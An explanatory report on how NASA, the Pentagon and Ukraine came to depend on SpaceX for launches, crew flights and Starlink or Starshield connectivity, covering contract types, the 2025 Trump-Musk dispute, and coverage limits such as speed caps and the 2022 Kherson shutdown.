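# Government Dependence on SpaceX and Starlink, and What It Implies for Reliance on a Leading AI Lab

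## What it means for a government to depend on one contractor

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite link whenever they flew faster than about 160 km/h, because somebody had set a speed limit on Starshield, SpaceX's military communications service. Two US officials and a Western official traced the order to the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), but a senior US official denied that President Donald Trump had made such a request.

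SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002 and still runs, carries most of the US military's important satellites to orbit, along with the astronauts whom NASA, the civilian space agency, sends to the International Space Station. It also owns Starlink, the largest satellite internet network in the world. A private firm's power to decide who uses such a service, and for what, matters most when the service is a critical capability, meaning one whose loss would stop a government from carrying out an essential task, such as reaching orbit or guiding drones. AI models could also be critical capabilities. The leading AI labs, a handful of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, sell to governments too. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and it now sells government agencies access to Grok, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration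 Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

### Market share, dependence and private discretion

A company with most of the market has the government in its power only if two other things are also true, and neither follows from its market share.

A contractor can have a large market share without the government depending on it. For example, one company might sell a ministry nine-tenths of its printers. If that company closed tomorrow, the ministry would buy from another one next week. The company also has no control over what the ministry prints after the printers are sold.

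A government depends on a contractor when replacing it would take longer than the government can manage without the service. This can vary by task, even with the same contractor. A space station with full storerooms can wait months for a cargo ship, but a crew steering a drone towards a target cannot wait a minute for a satellite link. A government can keep stocks so that it can manage for longer without the contractor. It can also make replacement faster by keeping a second source, which is another supplier able to deliver the same service when needed.

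A government can depend on one contractor even when it has hired a second, if the second isn't able to do the work. NASA's second source for crew flights was Boeing's Starliner capsule. Its thrusters malfunctioned on the way to the International Space Station in June 2024, and the two astronauts aboard came home months late in SpaceX's Dragon capsule, as TWZ's *This Is How U.S. National Security Has Become Dependent On SpaceX* (2025) recounts.

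A government can also depend on a supplier that is not a private company. In the years before Dragon began regular crew flights in 2020, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz rockets. The Russian state sold the seats, so it, not a firm, decided whether to provide them. Russia's share of the world's launches did not affect this dependence.

Private discretion is a company's practical power to decide who may use a service, where, and for what, regardless of the terms it has signed. A contract may forbid the company from interrupting service. If the company does so anyway, the customer can sue and may win, but a judgment two years later comes too late to prevent the disruption. Discretion can be harmless by itself. If a small video-calling firm closed a ministry's account, the ministry could switch to a competitor the same day.

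SpaceX combines all three. In 2025 it flew all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station and 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the National Security Space Launch programme, through which the US military buys launches of its important satellites, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). These shares do not show how many of the 11 military launches a rival could have flown, or how soon. The dependence is clearer for crew flights, because SpaceX is the only private company that NASA has certified to carry people to orbit.

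The government depends on SpaceX much more than SpaceX depends on the government. US agencies accounted for a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion. That total includes $3.2 billion from the AI business and the social network X, which SpaceX did not yet own in 2025. Without them, and assuming they sold almost nothing to the government, the share is about a quarter. Losing that revenue would hurt SpaceX, but cancelling the contracts as a punishment would also cancel the government's own launches, which would harm the government sooner than the company.

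### How Starlink works

Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites and roughly 13 million subscribers, according to Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026). The satellites fly in low Earth orbit. Traditional communications satellites sit much higher, where they appear fixed in the sky and a few can cover most of the globe, but their signals have to travel much farther. SpaceX says the delay on the older systems that many airliners carry is often more than 500 milliseconds. For Starlink, *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (Menth, Flüchter and Haala, 2026) cites a measured median round trip of 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is much better for steering a drone by video. Satellites in low orbit don't stay overhead for long, so users have to switch satellites every 3 to 12 minutes, and the network needs thousands of them.

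Users connect through a terminal, a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box according to *Starfield* (2026), a paper on the layout of such networks. The terminal steers its beam electronically to follow satellites as they move. The satellite sends the traffic down to one of more than 100 ground stations or, if none is in reach, passes it by laser to another satellite. The ground station then sends the traffic to a point of presence, where Starlink connects to the public internet. Starlink assigns each terminal to one point of presence, and customers cannot choose it or the ground station.

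A central controller assigns Starlink's satellites to terminals. SpaceX does not disclose how this works, so Menth and colleagues infer it from outside measurements, regulatory filings and a SpaceX patent, though the real network may differ from the patent. Researchers observed connections across the whole network changing at the same instant every 15 seconds, which would be unlikely if terminals and satellites made their own arrangements. The patent describes a controller that divides the ground into fixed cells, assigns satellites to each cell for a short slot, and sends out the schedule five to ten minutes ahead. Terminals play no part in calculating routes. According to *CosmicDancePro* (2026), a study of how solar storms affect Starlink, the controller assigns satellites to a terminal only after the terminal authenticates itself. A customer can therefore own a terminal and have full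 physical control of it, but still lose service as soon as SpaceX's software stops accepting it.

SpaceX can also attach conditions to that acceptance, and in its consumer business it does so routinely. They turn on the account, the place and the speed:

- **Account.** Starlink does not permit customers on its Residential plans to use a terminal in motion at all, while its Roam and Priority plans allow it.
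- **Place.** A standard Roam plan works on coastal waters only up to 12 nautical miles from shore, for at most five days in a row and 60 days a year.
- **Speed.** Roam and Priority plans once worked at up to 450 mph. SpaceX then cut the limit to 100 mph (161 km/h) and created aviation plans for faster users, at $250 a month for up to 300 mph and $1,000 a month for up to 450 mph, as Mobile Internet Resource Center reported. Private pilots who had relied on the cheaper plans for live weather data had to move to the new ones, Notebookcheck noted.

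An operator can grant or refuse service according to a terminal's location (a geofence) or cut off a terminal that moves faster than a set speed (a speed cap). Neither should need new equipment. If the network serves the ground cell by cell, it has to know which cell a terminal is in, and it can calculate speed from successive positions. An operator can also combine the two, so that a cap applies in one country and not in the next. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said Starshield-connected vehicles ran normally in speed tests elsewhere in Europe, as one would expect from such a combination. The threshold in Ukraine was also 161 km/h, the same speed SpaceX uses to separate ordinary travellers from pilots. The match does not settle who ordered the limit, but it suggests that a setting built for selling subscriptions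 can also serve as a military restriction.

### What Starshield adds and what it shares

The name Starshield refers to three things, which people often confuse when arguing about who controls it. It is a SpaceX business unit that builds military and intelligence systems, a communications service with stronger encryption than Starlink and its own terminals, and a family of satellites. The Pentagon has bought some of these satellites outright, including communications satellites for missile-warning missions and a spy constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American intelligence satellites.

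Musk wrote in October 2026 that the US government owns and controls Starshield systems, while SpaceX owns Starlink, a commercial service that customers may not use for offensive military action. His description of Starshield may be right for the satellites that the Pentagon bought, but it fits the Starshield communications service less well, since Defense News describes the Starlink constellation as that service's backbone. A soldier using the service has a different terminal and a different code from a household Starlink customer, but relies on largely the same satellites.

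Encryption keeps outsiders from reading an army's traffic, but it does not affect whether the network accepts a terminal. Even if, as Musk maintains, the government has the right to decide which Starshield terminals work and how fast they may move, SpaceX built and runs the network that puts those decisions into effect. In practice, the government depends on the company to carry out its instructions and no one else's.

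### Who owns the equipment and who operates it

How much discretion a company has depends a good deal on what the government bought. Four terms recur in the history of SpaceX, and they describe different aspects of a deal. "Cost-plus" and "fixed-price" describe how the government pays, "commercial service purchase" describes what it gets, and "other transaction agreement" describes which legal rules apply. A single deal can fit two of these descriptions.

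Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, whatever they turn out to be, plus a fee. Agencies use these contracts when nobody can say in advance what the work will cost, as with a new kind of rocket. The government normally owns the resulting hardware and either operates it or hires a firm to do so under its direction. This arrangement gives officials a great deal of control but gives the contractor little reason to save money.

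Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the price beforehand, and the contractor bears any cost overrun. If the government is buying an object, such as a satellite, it owns it on delivery and can choose who operates it. But if the government needs the maker's software, ground stations and engineers to keep the satellite working, it cannot easily give the job to anyone else.

When the government buys a commercial service, it pays for a result, such as a satellite in orbit, a crew at the station, or a month of internet access, and the company owns and operates the equipment. NASA buys crew flights on Dragon this way, at a fixed price. The government avoids the cost of building and maintaining a fleet and can benefit from what the company has developed for other customers, but it gives up control of the equipment. SpaceX reportedly proposed extending this model to Golden Dome, Trump's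 planned missile defence system, through a "subscription service" under which the government would pay for access to satellites it did not own. TWZ quotes a Reuters report that this could bring the system into use sooner, but that the government might lose control over its later development and price.

An other transaction agreement is a contract that an agency makes outside most ordinary procurement rules, often to move faster or to attract firms that would not otherwise deal with the government. These agreements have no standard ownership terms, so the two sides negotiate who owns the equipment, who operates it and who holds the rights to the designs and data. An agency with good lawyers and several eager bidders can get strong rights, but an agency in a hurry with only one plausible supplier probably will not.

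A company therefore has the most discretion when a government buys a service from it, because the company both owns and controls the system. Buying services has also given governments cheap launches and fast satellite internet, and they would lose some of these benefits if they went back to owning everything.

### Four ways to use a supplier's position

When a customer cannot replace a supplier, the supplier can refuse the service, limit it, raise its price or discontinue it. The supplier may do so in good faith, because of safety concerns, legal duties or a better use for its capacity, but the customer's difficulty is the same whatever the reason.

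A company can refuse service by declining to sign the next contract or by blocking terminals in a certain area from connecting to its network. In either case, the customer knows immediately that it has no service.

Limiting a service is subtler than cutting it off, because only some uses stop. If the contractor caps the speed at which a moving terminal can connect, a terminal in a trench still works but one on a fast drone loses its connection, and the unit flying the drone may at first suspect enemy jamming or a faulty part. A limit is also harder to challenge legally if the contract promised connectivity without specifying where, or at what travel speeds, it had to work.

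A contractor can raise its price without taking any technical step, though a technical limit can make the increase easier to impose. Starlink's 100 mph cap, for example, left private pilots to choose between a more expensive plan and no connection in the air. A government with a second supplier can negotiate over a price increase, while one without can argue for a while but ends up paying.

Discontinuing a service removes it for every customer, and it is the hardest of the four to reverse, since a company that closes a production line also loses the people who knew how to run it. In June 2025, after Trump talked of cancelling Musk's government contracts, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. He dropped the idea after another user advised him not to rush. Shareholders could not overrule such a decision, because Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes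 after the listing, according to the 2026 prospectus.

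## 2006 to 2025: how SpaceX became the main route to orbit

NASA and the Pentagon first hired SpaceX to depend less on other suppliers. When NASA signed its first agreement with the company in 2006, it was planning to retire the Space Shuttle, after which American astronauts would have to fly on the Russian Soyuz. That December, Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that launched the Pentagon's most important satellites and had no American competitor for those missions. ULA's Atlas V rocket used a Russian engine, the RD-180. SpaceX offered a cheaper American rocket with American engines.

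### Cargo, from a side bet to a necessity

In 2005 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years to help private companies build spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's own history of the programme, reports that the people who ran it thought of it as a "side bet". The agency expected to rely on the government rockets it was developing under its Constellation programme, or on its foreign partners' cargo spacecraft, and wanted a backup in case those fell short.

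In August 2006, NASA chose two companies so that they would compete, offering $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler, which was designing a reusable rocket. Both deals were Space Act agreements, NASA's version of the other transaction agreement. Under NASA's *Space Act Agreement* (2006) with SpaceX, the company earned a payment for each milestone it met, and NASA usually had 30 days to decide whether it had met one. NASA officials sat on the review boards, and SpaceX needed their consent for design choices that affected the station or the safety of a crew. NASA generally had no right to audit the company's financial records for the project, though the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, did.

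NASA ended its agreement with Kistler in October 2007 because the company could not raise enough private money. NASA had already paid it $32 million, and four months later gave the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets. Replacing a supplier was fairly easy at that stage because no one in orbit depended on Kistler's deliveries.

In December 2008 NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, although neither company had yet flown the rocket it would use. President Barack Obama cancelled Constellation in February 2010, and the Shuttle made its last flight in July 2011. By spring 2011 NASA was telling Congress that it depended on its cargo partners. In Hackler's account they had become "too important to fail", yet SpaceX's Dragon capsule did not reach the station until May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus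 not until September 2013. NASA depended on the two companies before either had delivered anything, mainly because it had given up its own means of supplying the station.

### What Falcon 9 would have cost by traditional methods

SpaceX's low costs made NASA more willing to rely on it. Over the whole cargo programme, NASA put $396 million into developing the company's rocket and capsule, and SpaceX put in $454 million. Hackler puts the cost of developing the Falcon 9 alone at about $400 million, as little as a tenth of what NASA had projected.

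The tenfold figure overstates the saving. It rests on a computer model that estimates a rocket's cost from the weight of its parts and from assumptions about how the builder organises the work. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) reports that in late 2010 the model estimated $3.98 billion for development and one flight rocket under NASA's usual practices, and $1.70 billion under more commercial ones. NASA staff then visited SpaceX and learned that the company had carried over more from its smaller Falcon 1 rocket, and bought more parts off the shelf, than they had assumed. With corrected inputs, the model estimated $1.38 billion for development and two test rockets under a cost-plus contract, and $443 million under a fixed-price agreement.

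About half of the gap between those last two figures comes from differences in what NASA counted. The cost-plus estimate includes about $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Much of the rest comes from NASA's assumptions. Its analysts assumed stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management for the fixed-price project, and the opposite for the cost-plus one, so the results cannot show whether a fixed price makes a team efficient.

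NASA did not study in detail why SpaceX had spent so much less than the first estimates. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its few layers of management and making parts in-house. It estimated that every dollar of work it subcontracted ended up costing $3 to $5 because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit.

SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence than the model. It was less than a third of the corrected estimate for a cost-plus contract, and NASA paid only part of it. That gave NASA good reason to buy crew flights in a similar way.

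### Crew flights and the price of a Soyuz seat

After the Shuttle retired, Russia could charge NASA a great deal. NASA bought 70 Soyuz seats for flights between 2006 and 2020 for a total of $3.9 billion, at prices ranging from $21.3 million to $86 million per round trip, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). Inflation explains some of that range, but NASA also had no other seller. It could not quickly buy more seats if it ran short, because a Soyuz took three years to build and the legal waiver that allowed NASA to pay the Russian government was expiring.

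In September 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for crew flights, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. According to *NASA Selects U.S. Companies for Astronaut Transport* (2014), the California Space Grant Consortium's copy of the agency's announcement, each company would fly at least one test with an astronaut aboard and then two to six missions. The companies could also sell seats to other customers. NASA hoped to stop relying on Russia by 2017.

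NASA supervised the crew capsules more closely than it had cargo. Hackler notes that it went back to ordinary procurement contracts to certify them, because lives were at stake. Both companies still ran late. They had trouble with parachutes, propulsion and the systems that pull a capsule away from a failing rocket, and in the programme's early years Congress provided less money than NASA asked for. By the time Dragon carried its first astronauts, in May 2020, only one American was left on the station.

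Dragon was also cheaper than the alternatives. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat on it would cost $55 million, compared with $90 million on Boeing's Starliner and about $84 million on Soyuz, according to GeekWire's *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs Boeing spaceship cost debate*. But NASA was counting on Boeing to avoid replacing one sole supplier with another.

### Starliner and the missing second crew supplier

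NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, partly to cover an expected gap in flights and partly to keep the company in the programme as a second supplier. The NASA Office of Inspector General later judged the extra money unnecessary and noted that NASA had never asked SpaceX whether it could fill the gap.

Starliner first carried people in June 2024, when it took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the station on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. After the thrusters malfunctioned, NASA spent the summer reviewing flight data and running ground tests. It then chose to land the capsule empty that September, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* reports. To bring the two astronauts home, NASA sent up a Dragon with two of its four seats empty. Wilmore and Williams landed in March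 2025, after more than nine months in space.

An independent investigation traced the failure partly to NASA. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes the findings, which NASA administrator Jared Isaacman presented in 2026. The investigators found that NASA had supervised Boeing so loosely that it did not know the spacecraft well enough to certify it with confidence. Boeing's design allowed propulsion hardware to operate outside its qualified limits. NASA's wish to keep two crew suppliers had also influenced its judgement of Starliner's risks. Isaacman is a former SpaceX customer who has flown on Dragon twice, but the investigators finished their work before he took office.

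The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, similarly describes NASA as overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight simulator training but did not use it. It then took 21 months to classify the test flight as a serious mishap. NASA was slow to recognize that it lacked a second supplier because it wanted one so much.

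Boeing's Starliner is unlikely to be certified before 2027, and its next flight will carry only cargo. NASA has spent an extra $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights in Starliner's place. It will also need to buy more crew flights to keep the station staffed until 2030, which in principle it can buy from either SpaceX or Boeing.

### Awards with a single winner

In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to land astronauts on the Moon with its large Starship vehicle, for about $2.9 billion. SpaceX beat the defence contractor Dynetics and Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded. AFP's *NASA chooses SpaceX to take humans back to Moon* (2021) called the choice of a sole provider a surprising break from the past.

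NASA chose only SpaceX mainly because it was short of money. It still wanted competition, according to the official explanation quoted in The Space Review, but its budget for the year could not cover even one award at the prices and payment schedules the bidders first proposed. SpaceX's bid was the lowest. NASA added Blue Origin as a second lander supplier in 2023, for about $3.4 billion, once it had more money. An agency short of money tends to choose the cheapest bidder and go without a second supplier, and for most of this period that bidder was SpaceX.

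In June 2024 NASA also hired SpaceX, for up to $843 million, to build a vehicle that will push the space station out of orbit so that it burns up over a remote stretch of ocean. NASA will own and operate the vehicle, which gives it more control than it has over Dragon. But the design is based on Dragon's technology, so NASA still needs SpaceX's engineers to finish the job.

### Getting into military launch

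SpaceX had to fight to enter the military launch market. In December 2013 the Air Force, which then bought the Pentagon's launches, committed to buying 36 rocket cores (main rocket stages) from ULA without competition. SpaceX sued over the purchase in April 2014. By early 2014 it had launched Falcon 9 eight times and had nearly 50 missions under contract, worth about $5 billion, according to a company statement on SpaceRef. But the Air Force had not yet certified the rocket to carry its satellites.

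The timing helped SpaceX because Russia had annexed Crimea a month earlier. The company argued that the Air Force was paying Russia for RD-180 engines while shutting out an American rocket, and Congress soon restricted the military's use of the engine. SpaceX dropped the suit in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, and the Air Force certified Falcon 9 that May. In 2016 SpaceX won its first competitive military contract, to launch a GPS satellite for about $83 million, though ULA did not bid.

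By 2020 the Pentagon had two working suppliers. In the second phase of the National Security Space Launch programme, it assigned 60 percent of missions to ULA and 40 percent to SpaceX (Roulette and Taylor, *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*). It rejected Blue Origin and Northrop Grumman, and Northrop soon gave up the rocket it had been developing for the competition.

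SpaceX moved ahead of ULA in the April 2025 awards. It won about $5.9 billion for an expected 28 missions, ULA $5.4 billion for 19, and Blue Origin $2.4 billion for seven, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025). The Space Force gives SpaceX's share as about 60 percent and ULA's as about 40 percent, but those figures leave out Blue Origin's missions. SpaceX has just over half of all 54 missions.

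These 54 missions are the ones where failure would matter most. The Pentagon put about 30 less demanding launches into a separate competition designed to let newer companies in. SpaceX won all nine launches in the first round, worth $733 million, as Davenport reported in *Pentagon may turn to Musk's SpaceX for military satellites*. In March 2025 the Pentagon admitted two newcomers, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space, but neither had successfully launched the rocket it planned to use.

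Musk was advising Trump at the White House when the Pentagon announced the April awards, and some of SpaceX's rivals feared that he would get favours. The awards are weak evidence of favouritism, because the Space Force had been working on them for nearly three years and SpaceX had won every award in the easier competition the previous autumn, before Trump took office. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Davenport that the company had no need to cheat, but that Musk's position would make people suspicious of every contract it won.

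### Why the competition did not last

The 2025 awards split the missions fairly evenly, with 28 for SpaceX and 26 for its rivals. Musk wrote on X that his competitors combined could not currently deliver even the 40 percent that SpaceX had not won. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the first year's orders were consistent with his claim. Space Systems Command (2025), the Space Force's purchasing arm, gave seven of the nine missions to SpaceX, for $845.8 million, and two to ULA, for $427.6 million. That is about $121 million a launch for SpaceX and $214 million for ULA. The missions differ in weight and orbit, so the price gap for identical work could be smaller.

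Reuse accounts for much of SpaceX's advantage because most of a rocket's cost is in its first stage, which powers the start of the flight. In NASA's 2011 fixed-price estimate, first stages made up about four-fifths of the cost of building the stages for two test rockets. ULA's first stages fall into the sea after use. SpaceX landed a first stage for the first time in December 2015 and reused one in 2017.

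Reusing a rocket saves money only if it flies often. The company still has to pay for its factory, launch pads and recovery ships, and with a handful of launches a year those costs would cancel out the savings. There were not enough outside customers to fill SpaceX's schedule, so it created its own demand with Starlink, whose satellites need regular replacement. SpaceX launched 134 times in 2024, more than everyone else combined, according to TWZ, and most of those flights carried Starlink satellites.

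TWZ also cites an estimate that SpaceX launched 84 percent of all satellites that reached orbit that year. The figure is a poor measure of how much governments depend on the company, since most of those satellites were its own. The number of launches matters more, because each Starlink flight spreads SpaceX's fixed costs over more launches and adds to Falcon 9's safety record. SpaceX can also try something new on these flights while risking only its own satellites. A rival with five launches a year learns more slowly, and a single failure can set it back by most of a year.

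Starlink also gives SpaceX a more flexible schedule, because the company can postpone one of its own flights if a government mission becomes urgent. A rival with a full list of paying customers cannot easily do that. The Pentagon used this flexibility when ULA fell behind, and in December 2024 SpaceX launched a GPS satellite that the Space Force had assigned to ULA. Even Amazon, which is building a competitor to Starlink and whose founder owns Blue Origin, bought Falcon 9 launches in 2023.

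The Pentagon's effort to end its dependence on a Russian engine weakened ULA, the only American company able to compete with SpaceX. ULA announced a new rocket, Vulcan, in 2015, partly to stop using that engine, and planned to fly it in 2019. Blue Origin delivered Vulcan's engines years late, and the rocket did not fly until January 2024. On its second flight, that October, one of its solid-fuel boosters malfunctioned, and the Pentagon took months to review the problem before certifying the rocket in the spring of 2025. By then the Pentagon had moved several of ULA's missions to SpaceX. ULA could not use the Atlas V instead, because it had sold all the remaining ones by 2021.

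NASA's cargo deliveries to the space station have also come to depend on Falcon 9. NASA still has two working cargo ships, Dragon and Cygnus, which Northrop Grumman took over when it bought Orbital's successor. The two ships backed each other up well in 2015. A Falcon 9 carrying a Dragon broke apart that June. In December, while Falcon 9 was still grounded, a Cygnus reached the station on an Atlas V. Orbital had bought that launch because its own rocket, Antares, had exploded the year before. A later version of Antares used Russian engines and a first stage built in Ukraine, and Northrop lost its supply of both after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Northrop is developing a replacement, but for now Cygnus also flies on Falcon 9, as NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA's Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation* notes. NASA could still use Cygnus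 if Dragon had a fault, but a fault in Falcon 9 could ground both ships.

A third cargo ship, Sierra Space's Dream Chaser, has yet to fly. NASA hired three cargo companies in 2016 so that it would have backups. But SpaceX kept flying while its competitors' vehicles were late, broken or short of parts, and picked up more work with each delay.

### June 2025: two threats to leave

The quarrel between Trump and Musk in the summer of 2025 tested this dependence. Musk left his White House post at the end of May. On May 31 the White House withdrew its nomination of Isaacman, a close associate of Musk, to lead NASA (Trump nominated him again that autumn). Musk then attacked Trump's tax and spending bill, as Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* recounts. On June 5 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars would be to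 end Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk responded with his short-lived threat to decommission Dragon.

Carrying out that threat would have cost SpaceX the rest of a crew contract worth roughly $5 billion. NASA would have lost its only American way of getting people to the station and its only ship that could bring experiments back. A Dragon was also docked at the station that week, due to take four of the crew home. Gargiulo (2025) argues in *US Space Strategy Can't Rely on SpaceX Alone* that the country would have depended entirely on Russia to reach the station. That is true for crews, and NASA had spent a decade and billions of dollars trying to end that dependence.

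Gargiulo concludes that the United States needs Musk more than he needs it. This is convincing for Dragon alone, since Starlink brings in far more money than flying astronauts does. It is less convincing for SpaceX as a whole, because SpaceX needs Falcon 9 to replace its Starlink satellites, and Falcon 9 takes off from pads on government land under federal licences. Musk could withstand the loss of one service but not a complete break with the government. He also dropped the idea within hours, so the episode is weak evidence of whether he would have gone through with it. It did show that NASA could not keep Dragon flying without SpaceX, because it had bought flights rather than capsules.

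Trump's threat led to a review. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing the value of each of their SpaceX contracts and whether another company could do the work. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), an Investing.com summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the aim as finding waste. But Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say* reports that officials were preparing for possible retaliation, and quotes one source calling the exercise "political ammunition". About $22 billion in contracts was at stake.

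The officials decided that they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Pentagon and NASA needed them too much, according to the Journal passage in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025). The finding carries some weight because the officials had every reason to find contracts to cut, since their president had just called for ending them. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, though, and did not publish the scorecards, so it is unclear how many of the contracts had no substitute and how many had one that would have been slower or more expensive.

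The government had more freedom over work it had not yet awarded. During the review, Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in the Golden Dome missile shield, Reuters reported. Giving new programmes to other companies would hurt SpaceX without grounding any astronauts or satellites, and over several years it could build up a real competitor. Moving the launches and crew flights it had already ordered away from SpaceX would take far longer than a quarrel on social media lasts.

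## 2022 and 2023: Starlink in Ukraine and the limits on its coverage

While NASA's dependence on SpaceX built up over a decade of contracts and failed competitors, Ukraine's army came to depend on the company within months, and no contract covered the army's use of Starlink.

### How the terminals arrived and who paid for them

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Early in the war a cyberattack, which Western officials blame on Russia, disrupted another satellite operator's service. On 26 February Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Ten hours later Musk answered that the service was on and more terminals were coming. It helped that SpaceX had been discussing Ukraine with the US government before the invasion, according to documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed.

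USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, delivered 5,175 terminals that March. It bought 1,508 and SpaceX donated the other 3,667, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Ukraine Response* (2025). USAID's contractor had found no other company that could provide internet from low Earth orbit in Ukraine. Each terminal came with three months of service, which SpaceX later extended.

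SpaceX got most of the public credit for the terminals. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in March 2022 that she did not think the United States had given the company any money for them, which The Independent contrasted with the USAID purchases. By October Ukraine had about 20,000 terminals, and other governments, charities and private donors had paid all or part of the price of about 85 percent of them. Poland alone had paid for almost 9,000. These figures come from SpaceX documents described in Marquardt's CNN report, *Musk’s SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*. SpaceX said it was paying a larger share of the monthly service costs, about 70 percent, though that share depends on the price it put on its own service.

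### An army on a civilian service

Ukrainian troops used Starlink to talk to their commanders, send back drone video, find targets, and correct artillery fire. In July 2022 General Valerii Zaluzhniy, the commander-in-chief, wrote to Musk that the military had deployed about 4,000 terminals and was losing about 500 a month in the fighting. He asked for 6,200 more, plus 500 a month to replace the losses. Drone crews in particular had no workable alternative (Fortune, 2023).

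Almost none of the paperwork allowed this. The organisations that received USAID's first 175 terminals signed agreements to use them only for civilian purposes. For the other 5,000, USAID drafted a longer agreement that ruled out any benefit to Ukraine's military, intelligence or police and required anyone who later received a terminal to accept the same limits in writing. Nobody signed it, and USAID's officials in Ukraine later did not know why.

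Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications, the agency that distributed the terminals, promised in a letter not to use them for military purposes. It then signed a shorter document that made it responsible for their "intended use", and passed 95 percent of them to other bodies, which may not have known about any restriction. SpaceX's terms for the terminals that USAID bought also banned their use in Donetsk and Luhansk, two eastern regions that Russia partly held. Neither the letter nor the shorter document mentioned this ban, and the Ukrainian agency sent 43 terminals there between May and August 2022. USAID did not ask where its terminals were until June 2024, after the inspectors had started work. Nearly half of the active ones were in territories that Russia fully or partially occupied.

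The inspectors looked only at USAID's terminals, about a quarter of those in Ukraine by October 2022. But the company described its other arrangements in similar terms. Shotwell said SpaceX's agreement with the Ukrainian government was for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals and banks, and that the standard agreement every Starlink customer signs limits offensive use.

The army therefore had no written right to service at the front. SpaceX must have known who was using the terminals, because it had Zaluzhniy's letter by July and, by its own account, told him to take his request to the Pentagon. Leaving the terms unchanged suited everyone involved for about seven months. In *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (Farrow, 2023), three people who helped bring Starlink to Ukraine said they had overlooked how much control Musk would have. One of them said that people were dying and nobody thought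 about it.

### The Kherson shutdown

In September 2022 Ukraine was fighting to retake Kherson, a region north of the Black Sea that Russia had seized earlier that year. Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer, Michael Nicolls, late that month to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order who spoke to Reuters. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and some of Donetsk lost coverage too. Hexagonal cells went dark on the company's internal map, which fits the cell-by-cell control that outside researchers have inferred from SpaceX's patent.

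At the front, drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later took Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters. In March 2025 he had written on X that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but that the company would never do so.

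Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, exactly when Musk gave it, how large an area it covered or how long the outage lasted. One of the three sources dated the order to 30 September, and the others to around then. A signals specialist in the region remembered losing service for several hours, while a drone expert remembered losing it for several days. The three sources believed Musk gave the order because he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations.

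Reports from the time support the main claim. In October 2022 Marquardt quoted people who said that outages had hit the whole front line as it stood on 30 September without warning, and that Ukraine now had to request service each time it liberated an area. A signals soldier told Farrow that his unit lost its connection when it crossed a line, and that commanders then had to drive towards the fighting to get within radio range.

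SpaceX most likely drew a new boundary at or near the front around 30 September. Some terminals would have lost service immediately, and others only when their users moved forward. The soldier's story could also fit an old boundary that advancing troops had reached, but Reuters' sources said that coverage had previously extended to Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia, and an old boundary would not have affected the whole front at once.

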